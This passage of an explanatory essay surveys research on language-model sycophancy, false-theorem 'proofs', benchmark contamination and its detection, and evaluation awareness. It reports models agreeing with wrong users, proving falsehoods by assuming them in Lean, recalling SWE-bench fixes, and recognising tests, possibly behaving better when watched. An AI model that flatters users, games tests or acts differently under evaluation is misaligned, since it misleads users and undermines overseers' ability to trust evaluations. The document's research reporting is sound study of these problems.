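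Developers can avoid much of this damage by stopping training earlier. The model's resistance to misleading text improved only slowly after about 500 steps, and copying collapsed well after that. Freeman's team used a version from step 800 for some later tests. They also tried having a second model revise the answers according to written rules, which protected an untrained model almost as well as training did. One rule was to ignore any detail that contradicts the model's own knowledge. This works for a sum, but a model that applied it to the café scene would change Orwell's 5 to a 4.

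### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Researchers call excessive agreement with a user *sycophancy*. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested for it by asking Google's Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed with 2,500 plainly false additions, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model disagreed almost every time. When the prompt introduced the user as a mathematics professor who agreed with the statement, all the models tended to agree too.

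The two prompts differed only in the user's opinion, which rules out some other causes. The false equation appeared in both, so copying alone would have produced agreement in both. The models had also already shown that they could reject the equation.

Every statement in the test was false, however, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. After Wei and colleagues gave the models extra training on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion, the larger ones almost always rejected the false sums, but the test could not show whether they would still agree with a user who was right. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) covers both cases by pairing users who believe that 18 − 12 = 5 with users who believe, correctly, that the answer is 6.

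Training can create the problem even when every example is correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses examples in which a user proposes the right greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. A model trained on them learns to confirm wrong answers too, because agreeing with the user was correct in every example.

A model can use the same words to agree with a wrong user as with a right one, but the two kinds of agreement differ inside the network. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied both with simple sums and facts. In the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the activations for the two were almost the same, but by the middle layers they were easy to tell apart. The researchers could make the model agree more often with wrong users without much change in how often it agreed with right ones. Without this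 intervention, the model almost never endorsed a false claim when it had answered the same question correctly under a neutral prompt. A simple false sum from a user is therefore much less likely to mislead it than it was to mislead Flan-PaLM.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a user's stated opinion reached the end of the prompt at around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model began to retrieve its answer at layer 17. Switching off a few of the attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophantic answers and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. They left out mathematics because calculation probably works differently from recalling facts, so the same heads may not matter for 2 + 2.

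The researchers also found that the question "Are you sure?" works through different heads, which suppress the model's original answer. Asking it is therefore a poor way to find out why a model answered 5. A change to 4 may mean that the model detected an error, or it may only be a response to being challenged, which might also have made the model abandon an initial answer of 4.

A better method is to have different users take opposite sides. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with nearly everyone about cats and dogs, whichever they preferred. On the shape of the Earth, it agreed with one side in every trial and never with the other. Models can still abandon settled facts when users repeatedly challenge them. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, a University College London study presented in November 2026 found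 that models answered simple climate questions correctly about 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing the right answers.

### False theorems

Models now show so little deference on simple sums that researchers have turned to harder mathematics. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 problems from that year's competitions so that each required a proof of a plausible but false statement. GPT-5 gave a "proof" for 29.0% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.2%.

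A request for a proof implies that the statement is true, and some of these failures probably occur because the model cannot find the flaw. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions when it had failed to solve the original, but only 21.5% when it had succeeded. The failures after a success are closer to the case of 2 + 2 = 5, because the model had shown that it could do the relevant mathematics. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first lowered its overall rate of such failures by 34.1 points, so it could have caught many of the errors that it let through.

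*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has newer figures from MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. One of its tests, BrokenArXiv, gives models 87 false statements to prove, made by altering claims in research papers from early 2026. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. The table compares these results with the models' accuracy on ordinary research questions.

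| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on research questions, but GPT-5.4 handled more than twice as many false statements correctly, so mathematical ability alone doesn't explain the differences. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 suggests that scores can change quickly.

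A model can even appear to prove a falsehood in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives models false steps to translate into Lean. In one example, the correct value, 45, had been changed to 51. Some models added the false equation as an assumption and then "proved" it from itself. The same method proves that if 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5, which is valid logic but doesn't show that 2 + 2 is 5.

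### Truth inside a story

If a reader of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* asks what O'Brien wants Winston to say, the answer is 5. Replying "4" would give the correct sum but misreport the novel. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes the general point that the same string can be correct within a game of make-believe but false about the world.

This does not mean that arithmetic works differently in Orwell's world. The torture scene depends on O'Brien holding up four fingers, not five. In the forbidden book that Winston reads, the supposed author writes that two and two might make five in politics or religion, but must make four for anyone designing a gun or an aeroplane. Even "5" slightly misstates the Party's doctrine, which is that the Party decides the answer. O'Brien also tells Winston that it is sometimes three.

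An evaluator could ask how many fingers O'Brien is holding up in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and how many he wants Winston to see. A model that answers "five" to both has recognised the famous number but misunderstood the scene. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) uses a more general pair of questions, "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" After a passage from the novel, only the first question is ambiguous.

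The closest evidence about what happens inside a network comes from role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters, such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. They trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning the model to play a character made it speak convincingly in that role, but raised the probe scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended 14.2% of those beliefs.

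The activations also partly reflected the character's point of view. False claims he would have believed scored higher than false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. So the model seems to represent, to some degree, what fits the role while still marking it as false. The researchers caution that their probes may partly measure how likely or coherent a statement is.

Something similar happens when a prompt supplies a false fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. In the output of a tool that translates activations into words, words such as "false" and "wrong" were more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. Neither study tested sums, but together they suggest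 that a model can write "2 + 2 = 5" in a story while its activations still mark the equation as false.

A model can complete a quotation without judging whether it is true. The narrator of the café scene reports that Winston traced "2 + 2 = 5" in the dust, but never claims that the sum is correct. To test whether a model is quoting Orwell or following the story it is given, an evaluator could write a similar scene for an invented novel whose rulers insist that two and two make seven. When the broken hero starts to write "2 + 2 =", a model that is following the story should continue with 7. If it writes 5, it is probably completing Orwell's line, and if it writes 4, it is giving the correct sum instead of following the story.

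## How do evaluators tell a memorised answer from a worked-out one?

Replacing the 5 in the tyrant's "2 + 2 = 5" with a 7 is a small *perturbation test*, in which the evaluator changes a number, a name or some wording and checks whether the model still succeeds. Researchers use larger versions of this test to detect *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can make a remembered answer look like a worked-out one.

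Perturbation, which means testing a model on altered versions of a question, helps little with 2 + 2 because a model could have memorised 2 + 3 and 7 + 1 just as easily. It is more useful with word problems, which have too many possible versions to memorise.

### New problems and new numbers

Much of the early evidence concerns GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models were getting more than 95% of its test questions right, but the questions had been public for three years. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested models on GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style without help from any language model. A model that had learned to solve such problems should do about equally well on both sets, while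 one that had memorised answers should do worse on GSM1k.

This comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Zhang's team discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer, then dropped more until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models whose training text predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

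The models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. The models that did worse could still solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but got more than half of the new problems right.

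A drop like this shows that part of the old score came from something specific to the old test, though not necessarily from memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, on the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to familiar text. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was modest. The main text reports a rank correlation of 0.36, while the abstract reports the same figure as a squared correlation, which would make the relationship stronger. One of the clear exceptions was Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B, which had one of the largest drops although it did not assign the test text an especially high probability. Developers can tune a model to a test without showing it the questions, for instance by training it on similar problems or by releasing whichever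 version scores best.

Writing new problems by hand is slow, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, generated them from templates. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with blanks, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions. The new questions required the same steps as the originals. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was higher than the model's typical score on the 50 new tests. The difference was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o.

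Mirzadeh's team were also struck by how much a model's score varied between the 50 tests. The gap between best and worst was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But random slips would produce gaps of this size. If a model has an independent 80% chance on each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

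or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart. The spread is therefore no evidence that a model depended on particular numbers.

The higher scores on the original questions are better evidence of contamination, though 21 out of 25 models is less decisive than it sounds. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would do better on them. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers changed only the names, and it returned when they changed the numbers. That could be because the models remembered the original answers, or because the new numbers were harder.

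In another version, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, in one case by more than 65%. The models can hardly have memorised 185, because the problem was newly altered. They matched a surface pattern instead, since a number after "but" in a school problem usually needs subtracting.

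### Easy questions for current models

School word problems are now too easy to reveal much about the best models, but those models still make mistakes on questions that most people find simple. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) to measure how often this happens. They published it in November 2026, the same month that a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

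The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. Kelly's team wrote new starting questions, so that they could not have appeared in training data, and kept only those that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four tries. Of the 18 models they then tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When scoring required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, these five averaged 86%. When scored on the best of several attempts, they reached 100%, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

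As with the idiom test, the stricter scoring explains some of the fall from 97% to 86%, since independent errors alone would lower 97% to about 89% over four questions ($0.97^4 \approx 0.89$). Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that had already caused an error, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general. The models are also improving quickly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months.

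A model that has memorised a well-known question should do well on the original wording and worse on all the others, while an unreliable model should make errors on any wording. None of the four variants in *Humanity's First Exam* is a well-known original, so failing one and passing the next is not a sign of contamination. *Humanity's First Exam* can detect only unreliability, whereas the comparison between GSM8K and its variants was an attempt to detect memorisation.

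Only 12 of the exam's 544 questions test general arithmetic, and pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Another 52 questions test whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against its usual output, which is closer to the problem of giving an unfamiliar reply to a familiar string.

### Addition in base 9

An evaluator can also make memorised answers less useful by changing the rules instead of the numbers. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and other models of the time two-digit additions in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as in ordinary base 10.

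In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 35 and 46, start on the right. Five and six make eleven, which is one nine with two left over, so write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives 82:

$$35_9 + 46_9 = 82_9$$

Converting to base 10 confirms that 35 + 46 = 82 in base 9. The first number is $3 \times 9 + 5 = 32$, the second is $4 \times 9 + 6 = 42$, and 82 in base 9 is $8 \times 9 + 2 = 74$, which is the sum of 32 and 42. A model that answers 81 has added 35 and 46 in base 10.

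The evaluator has to choose sums that need a carry in base 9, since a sum without one, such as 23 + 41 = 64, is written the same way in base 9 and base 10. This makes 2 + 2 useless for the test, as the answer is written 4 in every base from 5 upwards. It is written 11 in base 3 and 10 in base 4, and it is not written 5 in any base.

A model might answer 81 because it ignored the instruction about base 9. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues gave the same instruction but asked the easier question of which number comes next. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. A model that gets this right but adds incorrectly has understood the rule and failed to calculate with it.

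The team built 11 tasks on this plan. In one, the models had to run programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, they had to judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The models did better than guessing on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual rules. Wu's team concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

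This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the models had memorised their answers. Most adults would add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, although they have not memorised two-digit sums. They have practised one procedure until it is automatic, and the new rule interferes with it. Base 9 may also be harder for a model for reasons unrelated to memory. Wu and colleagues chose bases partly to keep the difficulty similar, but it is hard to make an unfamiliar rule exactly as easy as a familiar one.

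All the models in that study are obsolete. Reasoning models have since done much better on unusual versions of familiar tasks, as o1 did when it formed acronyms from the second letters of words. Part of *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark on everyday encounters between robots and people, states the local norms in the prompt. The researchers reversed those norms to see whether models were following the prompt or their prior knowledge. Models passed 57 cases under the original norms and 56 of those same cases under the reversed ones. This suggests that current models can follow a rule in the prompt even when it contradicts what they would normally expect. It doesn't show that they add equally well in every base, because following a social norm doesn't involve carrying digits.

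### Estimating exposure from probabilities

Perturbation and changed rules reveal contamination only indirectly, through its effect on scores. Another approach is to look for signs in a model's probabilities that it met a particular text in training. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used score of this kind, Min-K% Prob. It relies on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising, whereas a text from the training data contains fewer. The evaluator takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

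$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } K\%} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $E$ is the number of tokens in that lowest group. A score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text.

In a text of ten tokens, setting K to 20 means that only the two least probable tokens count. If the model gave those tokens probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, their logarithms are −1.61 and −2.30, and the score, which is the average, is −1.96. If it gave them 0.02 and 0.001, the logarithms are −3.91 and −6.91, and the score is −5.41. With a threshold of −4, the evaluator would conclude that the model had seen the text in the first case but not in the second.

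The score can wrongly suggest that a model has seen a string, or that it hasn't. A list of the whole numbers from 7,001 to 7,050 is so predictable that it would score close to zero even if it appeared nowhere in the training data. "2 + 2 = 5" could produce the opposite error. If the string makes five tokens, 20% of it is a single token, probably the 5. A model that gives the 5 a probability of 0.01 produces a score of −4.6, so the evaluator would conclude that the model had never seen this famous equation. The 5 is improbable because "2 + 2 = 4" is so much more common, but the score would also be low if the model had never seen "2 + 2 = 5".

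An improved version, Min-K%++, compares each token with the alternatives that the model considered at the same point:

$$z = \frac{\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. According to *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), this reduces the original score's instability on short texts. *Gap-K%* (2026) counts both versions among the best existing methods.

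The correction would not help with Orwell's equation, though. Suppose that after "2 + 2 =" a model gives 4 a probability of 0.97, 5 a probability of 0.01 and one other token the remaining 0.02. Then $\mu$ is about −0.154 and $\sigma$ about 0.704. The 4 gets a score of about 0.2, while the 5 gets

$$z = \frac{-4.605 + 0.154}{0.704} \approx -6.3$$

On this measure the 5 looks even less familiar.

These scores are not very reliable on longer texts either. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores based on probability have trouble separating texts a model has seen from texts it hasn't. In the GSM1k study by Zhang and colleagues, the models that assigned the lowest and highest probabilities to GSM8K's text were two versions of the same model, Mixtral-8x22b, yet their accuracy dropped by similar amounts on the new problems. Further training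 as a chat model had apparently changed the probabilities a great deal without a matching change in how much the model depended on the old test. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence about any one string.

### The order of the questions

Averaging over a whole benchmark gives a more reliable result. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test based on the order of the questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A model trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which, and so assign that order a higher probability.

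In its simplest form, the evaluator computes the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order, then does the same for many shuffled orders. The chance of a result at least this extreme without contamination is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffled orders tried}}$$

If the published order scores higher than all 999 shuffled orders, $p$ is 1 in 1,000. The researchers could detect contamination from a test set of 1,000 questions that appeared only a few times in the training data, even in a model with only 1.4 billion weights. They also examined four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

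*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, found much more evidence of contamination. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the test flagged every model except the base version of Google's Gemma 7B. The chat versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed signs of contamination on four multilingual test sets.

The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. One of those four sets, XQuAD, has several questions about each of its passages. If the published file keeps such questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it has never seen the file. The test can also miss contamination, for example when a model learned the questions one at a time from web pages that discussed them. It can't show that a model remembers any particular answer, and it doesn't apply to a single string such as "2 + 2 = 5", which has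 no questions to shuffle.

### Searching the training data

Evaluators with access to a model's training data can search it for a particular text, as OpenAI's researchers did when they looked for the sums they gave GPT-3. Outsiders can now do this for some open models whose training data is public. The search tool Infini-gram counts how often an exact string occurs in a very large body of text. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of an OLMo model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data.

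A match in the training data is the strongest evidence of exposure, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But a simple search can miscount. It would count the correct sum "1 + 2 + 2 = 5" as an instance of Orwell's equation, because the sum contains the string "2 + 2 = 5", and it would miss the equation's other spellings. Comparing the counts for "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" would give a rough idea of how much more often a model had seen the correct sum, but the evaluator would have to read a sample of the matches to learn how many were about the novel.

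Finding no match in the training data is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model may have learned the same fact from a paraphrase. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models at all.

### Recalling the fix for a bug

If the training data is private, an evaluator can instead give a model too little information to solve a problem and see whether it produces the answer anyway. The best-known recent case involves SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check whether the model's repair works. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that experienced engineers had checked, and developers began to quote their scores on it whenever they released a model.

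OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this coding benchmark. One reason was that models could recall the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to see how much they could reproduce. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the original fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence saying that a program shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It reproduced a fix that also covered a missing password, which the sentence didn't mention.

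That extra detail matters because a good programmer could have worked out the rest from the hint. The Gemini 3 Flash case is even clearer, because nobody can work out a bug from an ID number. The questioning could also have leaked information, because GPT-5 had access to the correct repair. OpenAI had another model check every strong case for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

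Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common this was. Human experts gave each model a task's ID and a few general facts about the bug, then added more specific ones round by round until the model produced something not in the prompt. By the experts' standards, every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled details of the repair itself or of the tests.

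The 18% is stronger evidence than the 65%, which includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function. A model that knows Django, a popular web framework included in SWE-bench, could often guess where a bug is from a general description without remembering the repair.

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working repairs because they required a function name that the description didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. About 82 tasks were therefore faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. A model without prior knowledge of the benchmark would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

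Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. A model trained on the original fix can supply the function name that the hidden test requires, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen the fix fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an "edit_only" setting that the task description left out, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django added this setting in about version 4.1. The model had probably learned this from Django's release notes, so a model can have an unfair advantage on a test without seeing it.

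In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. After a later audit, the company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### Disguising familiar code

Chen and colleagues also used perturbation to test how much models depended on familiar code. They reworded the bug reports, renamed the files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the programs did. For instance, QuerySet, a central component of Django, might become LedgerSuite. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

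| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Gemini's larger drop is not directly comparable with the others, because Chen's team tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. In the three models for which the team tested each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the bug report made no difference to two of them and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points.

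The models also took more steps when the code was disguised. In one Django task, a model took 37 steps with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, but submitted the same repair both times. It could no longer go straight to the right part of the code, but it still solved the problem. In the two models analysed, more than 80% of the extra steps involved finding, reading or trying out code, and few involved editing or testing.

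Even so, the lower scores don't show that the models had memorised the repairs. Names carry information, so renaming everything in Django would also slow down a developer who knew it well. The models may have scored lower because they could no longer use legitimate knowledge of how Django works.

### What exposure and failure leave open

A model's training data can include test questions without raising its score on the test. The developers of Llemma, a family of mathematical models, published its training data and found a few GSM8K problems there, yet Llemma did almost as well on the new problems in GSM1k as on those in GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score showed no sign of dropping on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral took special care to keep GSM8K out of the training data for its largest model alone. They suggest instead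 that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve the problems, and does so whether or not it has seen them before.

Failing a variant does not prove that a model memorised the original answer. The variant may be harder, the model may have made a random error, or the change may have removed useful information. The model may also have mistaken a deliberate change for a typing error, which is why Yan and colleagues told models that the wording of their altered puzzles was correct. The riddle study avoided some of these problems by checking whether a model's memory of each riddle predicted its errors.

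Another way to separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of difficulty is to make the same change to material that the model can't have seen. If the change simply makes tasks harder, scores should fall on old and new tasks alike. The part of the fall that familiarity might explain is therefore

$$(\text{old}_{\text{original}} - \text{old}_{\text{changed}}) - (\text{new}_{\text{original}} - \text{new}_{\text{changed}})$$

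Chen and colleagues made this comparison with 110 bugs reported after GPT-5.4-mini came out. The model solved 17.27% of them with the original code and the same share with the disguised code. Its score on the old tasks had fallen by 11.2 points, so the formula attributes the whole fall to familiarity.

This supports the view that GPT-5.4-mini benefited from having seen the old code, but the new tasks were much harder for it, and it solved only 19 of 110 (17.27%). On the old tasks, it had lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would have left it with 14 or 15 successes instead of 19, and random variation could mask a difference that small.

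## Can a model tell why a prompt is familiar?

A model may do better on code it was trained on without being able to report that the code was in its training data. People have a similar difficulty. *Familiarity* is the sense of having come across something before, and *recollection* is retrieving where and when. In 1980 the psychologist George Mandler illustrated the difference with the example of seeing a man on a bus. You are sure you know him, but you have to search your memory before you realise he is the butcher from the supermarket.

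People can easily mistake why something seems familiar. In a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby and colleagues, volunteers read a list of names that weren't famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. A day later, the volunteers were more likely to judge those names famous, because the names seemed familiar and the volunteers had forgotten the list.

In 1991 Jacoby published a way to measure familiarity and recollection separately. Volunteers read some words and hear others. If they have to pick out every word they have met, they can accept a word they read either because they recollect reading it or because it merely seems familiar. If they have to pick out only the words they heard, recollecting that they read a word lets them reject it. They then accept it by mistake only when it seems familiar and recollection fails. With $R$ for the probability of recollection and $F$ for the probability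 of familiarity,

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{any word}) = R + (1-R)F$$

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{heard words only}) = (1-R)F$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $R$. If volunteers accept 80% of the words they read under the first instruction and 30% under the second, $R$ is 0.5 and $F$ is 0.6. The method works because recollection lets people withhold a response that familiarity alone would produce.

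### What carries over to a model

Language models have something roughly like familiarity. Training on a text usually makes a model assign it a higher probability, and some models contain internal signals that distinguish names they can recall facts about from names they can't.

Language models have no obvious counterpart to recollecting an episode, at least for training. Each training text changes the weights slightly, but the model keeps no dated record of having processed it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache list the lack of an episodic memory among the main differences between Claude and a person. Conversations don't change Claude's long-term connections either.

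Within one conversation, though, a model can do something much closer to recollection, because attention can reach any earlier token. If a user pasted the café scene from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* into the chat twenty messages ago and now types "2+2=5", the model can find the scene and point to it, and the user can scroll up to check.

A model can also learn facts about where a phrase comes from, just as many people have learned that "2 + 2 = 5" is from Orwell without reading him. It is therefore reasonable to ask a model where the phrase comes from, but not how it learned that. If it answers "I read the novel during training", that is only a plausible explanation, because it may have learned the connection from study guides instead. Only someone with access to the training data could investigate.

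### What "This is from Orwell" could mean

A model could reply "This is from Orwell" because it retrieves an association between the equation and the author, much as it would between "France" and "Paris", or because it infers the source from the content. If an evaluator wrote a new sentence about a telescreen, for example, a model might reasonably but wrongly attribute it to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Evaluators can use such sentences to find out how much a model relies on inference.

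A reply such as "I recognise this line" goes further, because it describes the model's own state. The words alone are poor evidence of that state, since people write them in conversations about books and a model can learn to do the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 was a similar case of repeating what people write. To show that the reply reports a state, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the reply changes with it.

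None of the experiments below asked a model whether it had seen a particular quotation in training. Most of the evidence is about a different kind of recognition, which developers have a strong practical reason to study.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that a prompt is a test. It matters to developers because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use.

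In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92.

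A model can get such a score without remembering the tests, because exam questions have a recognisable style. Asking a model about a prompt may also lead it to use clues it would otherwise have ignored. Researchers have to look inside the network to learn what the model had recognised before it was asked.

### Translating activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), introduces a method for describing a model's activations in words. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* writes a short description of the activations at one token. The *reconstructor* uses only that description to estimate the original activations. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the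 estimate more accurate.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the real activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing the average. It does not mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

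The descriptions contain many false details, and further training did not make these rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. A description of "2 + 2 = 5" as a line from dystopian fiction would therefore deserve more trust than a mention of Winston's café table.

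Fraser-Taliente's team used the method to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens from each response into descriptions, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

That threshold is so low that a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The comparison with real use is reassuring but small. The researchers flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's state. Adding a pattern associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all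 of them.

Some descriptions named a benchmark, such as SWE-bench, a set of software bugs whose repairs several models can recall. This is close to naming a source, but the wording "Consistent with swebench task format" suggests that the format may have been the clue. Tests with rewritten prompts support this reading. The researchers turned a chemistry exam question into a chatty request from someone in a laboratory, but kept the measurements and the four possible compounds, which should have left much to recognise for a model that remembered the question itself. Across eleven evaluations, the rewritten prompts produced equal or lower awareness, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

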